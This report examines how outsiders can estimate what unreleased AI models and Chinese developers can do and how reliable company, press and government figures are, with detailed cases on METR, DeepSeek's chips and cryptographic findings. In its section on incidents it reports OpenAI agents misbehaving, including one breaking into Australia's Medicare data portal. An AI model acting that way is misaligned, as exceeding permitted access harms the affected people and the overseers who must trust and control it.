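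METR based its estimate of progress partly on benchmark scores, which since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that an earlier estimate, without the latest internal models, was about 1.7. The difference is small compared with the interval. Thezvi argues that the pattern matters more, because one big jump could explain the public scores alone, while the internal scores show continued fast progress.

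A small lead on a general index can still matter for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. It is therefore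 well established that the models exist, but outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement of exactly how strong they are.

There is less evidence from other companies. In late 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published new mathematics that they credited to internal models. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. AI agents produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from a mathematician. OpenAI's six papers of 4 December disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces.

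A correct proof is hard evidence of what a system can do at its best. It doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve, how much compute the company used, or whether a public model with the same compute and guidance could have done as well. An "internal version" may also differ only slightly from the public one.

A company's wording can hint at unreleased models. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The phrase allows for an earlier internal model at that level, but OpenAI could have used it even if there were none.

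Incident reports are useful only if they identify the model involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to "models from OpenAI", which could mean public models, internal ones or both.

A model can also be partly released. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra would soon be broadly available but that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A list of released models would include Astra, even though the public could not yet use the capabilities that most concern an assessor.

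### The undisclosed cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that in recent months, "while testing unreleased models", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both statements could be true if an attack is still impractical or nobody else knows how to carry one out.

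The companies benefit from making their models look powerful, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But the NSA's warning supports their claims. The companies are also moving their systems to new cryptographic standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans, an expensive and disruptive change that suggests they take the findings seriously. The NSA asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

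According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and was designed to withstand quantum computers. The affected systems are therefore probably among the older ones it is meant to replace. Outsiders don't know which ones, how much faster an attack would be, or how much of the work the models did. Without the dates, they also can't calculate how far the unreleased models were ahead of public ones at the time.

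Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was less dangerous.

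Those two attacks also show that some results are much harder to check than others. Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys. A modest speed-up like the one for AES is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

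If the unpublished attacks are practical, the companies could demonstrate them without revealing how they work. For example, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and challenge the companies to forge a signature for it. This wouldn't work for a weakness that only cuts the time an attack takes from a billion years to a million.

### Extrapolating from public models

When there is no direct evidence about an unreleased model, an assessor can extend the trend in public ones. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The calculation is:

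**unreleased model's horizon = public horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)**

For a model six months ahead:

1. 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67 doublings.
2. 2^1.67 = 3.17.
3. 27 × 3.17 = about 86 hours.

This is roughly two working weeks, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The unreleased model is six months ahead in ability, which is different from being six months old.
- The trend continues beyond the best public model, and the unreleased model lies on it.
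- The 27 hours is accurate.
- Both models get equally good tools and the same computing budget.
- The unreleased model's strengths are in the same kinds of work, mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check.

The lead is the hardest of these to justify. Model 2's lead of about a month on Anthropic's index would give an estimate of only 33 hours. The table shows that the doubling time matters less when the lead is short. Its two slower rates come from an earlier version of the measurements, in which METR (2026) found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days over the whole period.

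| Lead over public models | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 33 hours | 32 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 44 hours | 37 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 71 hours | 51 hours |

The starting figure is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, but it still has to estimate how long people need for each one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 86 hours could be anything from 37 to 197.

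The same reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, which would move the 86-hour figure only to between 77 and 98 hours. An assessor can therefore be more confident in the ratio, that a model six months ahead handles tasks about three times as long, than in the 86-hour figure.

The estimate could be too low because companies can spend far more on running a model for their own research than most customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, suggests something like 10,000 times as much. That number is only a loose guess, but even a much smaller difference could let a company get results that no customer has seen from a public model.

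AI may perform less well on real work than the benchmark suggests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. In OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, measured at an 80 percent success rate, task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is a good reason not to read 86 hours as two weeks of an employee's ordinary work. It doesn't refute the estimate for well-defined tasks, which include many of the steps in a cyberattack.

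### Estimating models that lag behind

The method can also estimate what downloadable models can do from what closed ones can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2026 finding that downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the same lag applied to METR's tasks, the best downloadable model would have a time horizon of about 7 to 8.5 hours when the best closed model reached 27 hours.

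That calculation is risky because it combines a lag from one field with a trend from another. A May analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026 on its general index, which would give 12.5 hours. Estimates of the lag also differ between assessors. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber.

Using the cyber lag to predict a cyber result is safer. GPT-6 Astra broke into the simulated Zero Energy network, and OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release the model. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, one of them should be able to do the same around March or April 2027. The prediction could be wrong if Zero Energy requires a skill that those models are especially slow to learn, or if Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of their best models.

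The lag of downloadable models is measured against public closed models, so they are further behind the best models in existence. If a company's internal model were three months ahead of its public one in cyber, downloadable models would trail the internal model by nine to ten months.

The best downloadable model gives a minimum estimate of what a secretive state or company can do, because anyone with enough chips can run it, even if they haven't trained one as good themselves. That minimum is already high enough to cause harm. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

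### Why compute held does not reveal capability held

An outsider can't infer a developer's capabilities from its chips alone, because the developer could use the same chips in very different ways. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak for a year, 100,000 H100s could train about 125 models at the EU threshold, or a single model with 125 times as much compute. The developer could also train no models that year and use all the chips to answer customers' questions.

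Better methods can also raise capability without more chips. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an assessor watching only the company's compute would have missed it. Such methods can spread to rivals through publications, former employees or leaks. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster.

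A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

A group that steals a model gets its capabilities without the compute needed to train it, so the group's compute can't be used to estimate what its models can do. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1 terabyte. Copying it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. According to the Greek news site Tothemaonline, the Financial Times has reported gaps in how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their advanced models from state-backed hackers. The companies said in a joint statement that they had tightened security around their most capable models. Neither the reporting nor the statement shows that anyone has stolen one.

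A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Two ordinary servers with a total of 16 H100s have enough memory to hold that 1-terabyte file and run one copy. With 100,000 H100s, the thief could run more than 6,000 copies. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how widely someone could use a model than to how capable it is.

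## How reliable the reported figures are

A figure deserves more trust if its source has a good record, gains little by distorting it and would be penalized for an error. The threat of a penalty can change what a source is willing to say. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, had publicly denied any chip diversion. On 1 December 2026 he testified in private to members of two House committees, and one lawmaker said afterwards that Huang had "admitted under oath" that some chips had gone to China (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). Prosecutors had brought new cases since his denials, so the oath may not be the only reason his answer changed.

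### DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours

DeepSeek's figures are a good test case because outsiders have argued about them for almost two years and new evidence keeps appearing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the 2.788 million chip-hours into 2.664 million for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for final adjustments. The total equals about 57 days of work on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s and would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to the report, this excludes earlier research and experiments.

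Most headlines in January 2025 omitted that exclusion and gave $6 million as the cost of the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) compared this to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product.

The reported chip-hours look plausible. Epoch AI multiplied the report's 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens by its 14.8 trillion tokens and got 2.66 million for the main run, but this shows only that DeepSeek's arithmetic is consistent. A better check is to calculate what share of the chips' peak speed the training would have required. V3's size and training data imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while 2.664 million chip-hours at the H800's 16-bit peak would allow 9.5 × 10²⁴, so the chips would have run at 35 percent of their peak.

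That is an ordinary result for a large training run, and Stratechery also found the figure plausible after a similar calculation. If DeepSeek had used 50 percent more chip-hours, as ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate assumed, its chips would have reached 23 percent of their peak, which is mediocre but possible. If it had used ten times as many, they would have reached less than 4 percent, which is hard to believe of a team known for efficient code. The main weakness of this check is that outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek trained on.

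In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that Nvidia's internal records gave the same figure as DeepSeek's report, 2.788 million GPU hours, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*. Nvidia's engineers had worked with DeepSeek and may have known the figure firsthand, but the sentence he quoted from the records appears word for word in DeepSeek's report, so Nvidia's staff were probably repeating it.

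### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which used some of them for trading. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. The estimate looks much smaller in H100e:

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
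| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 (the remaining Hoppers) | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| **All Hoppers** | **50,000** | **24,500** |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guesses that he had seen a post by Patel about "over 50k Hopper GPUs" and assumed they were all H100s. If so, the mistake doubled the estimate of DeepSeek's computing power.

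The House committee's figure of 60,000 chips or more was SemiAnalysis's estimate with the A100s included, so it does not confirm the original. The committee also stressed that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the United States currently restricts. Those chips were restricted in April 2025, but most had been legal to sell to China when they were bought. High-Flyer bought the A100s before any controls existed, Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules at the time, and the H20 was not restricted until that month. Only the estimated 10,000 H100s were restricted from the start. The committee was recommending tighter controls, and its wording made the existing ones look more widely violated than the list of chips suggests.

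A large stock of chips is compatible with a small training run. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4 percent of a stock of 50,000. The reported costs are compatible too, because they cover different things. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that a final run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. At that ratio, developing V3 would have taken at least $28 million of computing at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion figure is for buying all the servers, which DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use for years and for many purposes.

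The free part of SemiAnalysis's article doesn't explain how it counted the chips. It refers readers to a paid database, so SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to publish striking numbers. But it also loses customers if the numbers turn out to be wrong. Later evidence supports one part of its account and casts doubt on another. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in a supplement to a 2025 article in *Nature*.

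In the same disclosure, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1, its reasoning model built on V3, at $294,000. Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its original paper because readers could have inferred a larger stock of chips from it. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of V3's total and too few to support that inference. The figure is DeepSeek's own, however, and probably leaves out failed experiments, as the figure for V3 did.

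### The 2026 leak and the traces in the weights

In July 2026 a transcript of a supposed four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. Bloomberg had not verified it, according to a report carried by Fortune (2026). DeepSeek paused a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his remarks. This suggests the meeting took place, but it doesn't show that every sentence in the transcript is accurate.

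According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. He added that bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". People rarely invent admissions that could get them into trouble, which makes the remark about noncompliant chips more credible. But Liang was speaking to investors, who would have been glad to hear that DeepSeek could still get Nvidia's chips.

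Liang also reportedly equated the 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham finds this reasonable for answering users' requests, where three to five Huawei chips match one of Nvidia's. For training a leading model, the ratio is eight or ten to one, so the same 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's.

The claim that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei chips has a similar problem. Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of V4's training, but "training" covers several stages. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could have handled much of the later work, such as generating practice answers, but that no public evidence establishes that they did the compute-intensive first stage.

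V4's published weights contain better evidence about that stage. In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs described a way to identify the chips that created a model's starting weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains the method:

1. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers. A standard program generates them from a starting value called a seed.
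2. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the same seed puts the numbers in different places on chips with different numbers of cores. Hopper chips have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.
3. Some of the numbers survive training almost unchanged, for example those for characters that never appeared in the training data.
4. The researchers try seeds and core counts until one combination reproduces the surviving numbers.

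*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. For the older V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a Blackwell chip failed to reproduce them. The V3 result supports DeepSeek's statement that it used Hopper chips, but it can't confirm that they were H800s, because the H100, H800 and H200 leave the same trace, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* notes.

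The researchers also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the developers every time. Twenty-four successes alone are consistent with an error rate of up to 12 percent, but a bit-for-bit match of hundreds of rows is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. The results also suggest that developers are honest about the type of chip they used, at least those who chose to name it.

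Press reports have overstated the study's finding. Financial Express wrote that the study found leading Chinese models "were trained using" Blackwells, but the researchers said their evidence "supports, without proving" the claim that the models were trained on these chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The evidence also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules, since DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. The researchers estimated that the larger V4-Pro needed about 3,000 Blackwells, but said they weren't confident in their chip counts.

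Only anonymous sources have said that the chips were in China and that they were smuggled there. In The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025), six people said that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to The Decoder, a US official later told Reuters that the chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove technical traces of them before release. The official was right about the type of chip but at least partly wrong about the removal, because DeepSeek left in a trace that showed the type.

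| Claim | What it is true of | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| V3 cost $6 million | Rent for the final training run | As the cost of developing V3 |
| R1 cost $294,000 | Extra training on top of V3 | As the cost of a complete model |
| DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | Perhaps 50,000 Hoppers of all kinds | It doubles the computing power |
| DeepSeek used tens of thousands of restricted chips | Chips restricted by April 2025 | Most were legal when bought |
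| 16,000 Huawei chips equal 4,000 of Nvidia's | Answering requests | Training a leading model |
| V4 trained on Huawei chips | Possibly some later stages | No evidence for the first stage |

### Statements to investors and launch claims

Companies tend to be more careful when investors can sue them. For example, Elon Musk announced 1 gigawatt at Colossus 2, about four times what Epoch AI found in operation, but the power figure in his company's stock-market filing was consistent with the hardware, although the wording was ambiguous.

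A company facing legal risk can still leave its terms undefined and withhold what it would rather keep private. The risk also depends on the setting. Liang was speaking to investors too, but in a private meeting, with no published document that a regulator could check against the facts.

Press statements carry less risk and are often technically true. Responding to the House committee in January 2026, Nvidia said that China had enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare". ChinaTalk counts about 2.4 million Chinese-made chips, so the claim could just about be true if the military needs few of them. But those chips have only as much computing power as 904,000 H100s, and Chinese companies want them for other uses. Nvidia was arguing that its sales to China did no harm, and counting chips instead of computing power helped its case.

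### What developers report about capabilities and incidents

A developer can report an accurate test score for a system that customers cannot use. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. When Epoch AI, which created the test, tried the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 percent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The public o3 was also a different model from the one announced in December. An outsider who used the 25 percent figure for the released product would have overestimated its score by a factor of about 2.5.

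Companies' errors don't always make them look better. OpenAI's early warning about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities also advertised a powerful model, but it obliged the company to prepare stronger safeguards.

Incident counts are unreliable mainly because incidents are disclosed late. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even a careful count of known incidents in August would have missed it.

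The 19 cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. They are a minimum, because OpenAI can report only what it noticed, and nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how many tasks its agents performed. A rival that has published nothing may have had fewer incidents, searched less thoroughly or chosen not to report what it found. Treating a long list as proof that a company is dangerous would give every developer a reason to report fewer incidents.

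Disclosure in general has been getting worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues score companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and the effects of models after release. Part of the fall may come from new companies and tougher questions in the 2025 edition. The score is based on how much companies publish, not on whether it is accurate, so a high score does not mean the published figures are right.

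Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined what developers said about training hardware for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. Among well-known developers, Zhipu AI was the only one whose documents mentioned training on Huawei's chips. Other developers may have used these chips without saying so, and a count based on documents would miss them.

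Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. A rival could use exact compute figures to work out a company's plans, and a supplier could use them to demand a higher price. Publishing the location and layout of a data centre could help someone steal a model, and a detailed account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. Chinese developers who named their source of Nvidia chips could lose access to them. These are good reasons for not telling the public everything, but much weaker reasons for not telling an auditor bound to secrecy. They also don't explain a three-month wait before telling a government about a break-in to its own system.

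### Government figures

Chinese officials present rising compute totals as an achievement, and outsiders can see no penalty for overreporting. Still, the national total for the end of 2025 is close to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, so the official figures seem usable for estimating roughly how much compute the country has. They are much less reliable for measuring growth, because the ministry appears to have changed its unit and the two agencies' totals conflict.

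American officials have had reasons both to overestimate and to underestimate. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, put China's chip output in 2025 at no more than 200,000, and officials estimated that only 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Both figures suggested that the controls work, but the Supermicro indictment later made the second look much too low. Officials published no method for either estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether they lacked evidence, counted something narrower or preferred a low number.

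Lawmakers who want tighter controls tend to cite large numbers. A House committee said the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That number is the right one for judging the government's policy, but it is only an upper limit on how much compute those approvals added to China's stock.

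A figure is more convincing when it weakens the argument of the person citing it, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' deliberately high assumption about Huawei's output.

### How far outside estimates have missed

Companies have occasionally disclosed a number that Epoch AI had estimated. The misses range from 4 to 79 percent:

| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
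| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, first estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, later calculation | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 36% too high |
| Nvidia's Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| CoreWeave's 2025 revenue | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion | 4% too low |

The comparisons with the smallest errors are also the weakest tests of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions after seeing Nvidia's Hopper figure, and its CoreWeave estimate started from CoreWeave's own chip count. The Trainium2 estimate had the least company data behind it and the largest error. This pattern suggests that Epoch AI's Nvidia totals can be trusted to within about 20 percent, but that its estimates for chips a company makes for itself could be off by nearly a factor of two.

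None of these checks applies to smuggling, because nobody can disclose the true total. An assessor can look only at how estimates change. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the news of the alleged Supermicro scheme. An estimate that already allows for undiscovered smuggling shouldn't rise every time investigators discover some. The increase means that the scheme was larger than the model had allowed for, which is a reason to suspect that the earlier estimate was too low. The later one may also be too low if other schemes of that size remain hidden.

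ChinaTalk's range for total Chinese compute is also narrower than its analyst's stated uncertainty. The top of the range is only 2.7 times the bottom, but the analyst wrote that they were confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude and that it would be shocking if it were much more accurate than that.

Published corrections are a better sign than a lack of them. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of its corrections, which includes the double count of Oracle's chips, but its smuggling study still gives two ranges for the detection rate and dates ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate to 2025. The study also thanks the people who produced the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates for their comments. Such expert readers can catch mistakes, but their involvement, like the shared inputs, is a reason not to treat the three estimates as independent.

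Outside organizations also have interests, and not all of them are commercial like SemiAnalysis's. ChinaTalk uses the uncertainty of its own estimate to argue that cloud companies should be required to identify their customers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open about this. These interests don't prove that any number is wrong, and readers can allow for them more easily when the calculation is public, as ChinaTalk's and most of Epoch AI's are.

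### The missile gap

US estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 are a rare case in which the truth later came out. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The intelligence agencies were estimating how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union could fire at the United States:

| Date of the estimate | Soviet missiles or launchers in 1961 |
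|---|---:|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number, known later | about 4 |

The first estimate was too high by a factor of at least 35. Analysts knew that the Soviet Union had tested a working missile, and they knew roughly what its factories could produce. They calculated how many missiles it would have if it built them quickly, and assumed that it would. But the missile was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a better model.

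They had few ways to discover the mistake. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the flights stopped in May 1960, so launch sites missing from the photographs might not exist or might be somewhere else. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had reason to exaggerate and boasted of mass production. Air Force intelligence also had reason to exaggerate, because its service wanted more missiles of its own. In June 1961 it gave higher numbers than the main estimate, while Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower ones.

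The US estimate of Soviet long-range missiles fell in September 1961 because new satellites had photographed most of the places where launch sites were likely to be. More argument about Soviet factories would probably not have settled how many missiles there were. Estimates of Huawei's chip output based on its supply of parts could also be too high if Huawei makes fewer chips than it could. AI chips are harder to photograph than launch sites, but counting them at a sample of data centres would serve the same purpose.

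### Rating the figures

| Kind of figure | How far to trust it | Check that would improve it most |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chip-hours for one training run | Plausible for the stages it names | Re-running a random part of the training |
| Cost announced at a launch | Poor guide to the cost of development | Accounts that separate research from the final run |
| Chips or power in a securities filing | Good, but the terms may be vague | A stated definition of power and type of chip |
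| Developer's own test scores | Fair, though perhaps not for the public model | An outside test of the released version |
| Developer's list of incidents | A minimum, often months late | A reporting deadline and the number of tasks run |
| Chinese official compute totals | Fair for size, poor for growth | A list of facilities with the precision used |
| Officials' estimates in export debates | Poor without a method | Publication of the method and what it counts |
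| Outside counts of chips sold | Within about 20% for Nvidia, worse for other designers | Unit sales from each designer |
| Outside estimates of smuggled chips | Could be wrong by a factor of two or three | Audits of randomly chosen buyers |
| Leaks and anonymous sources | Poor alone | Physical or technical traces, such as those in weights |
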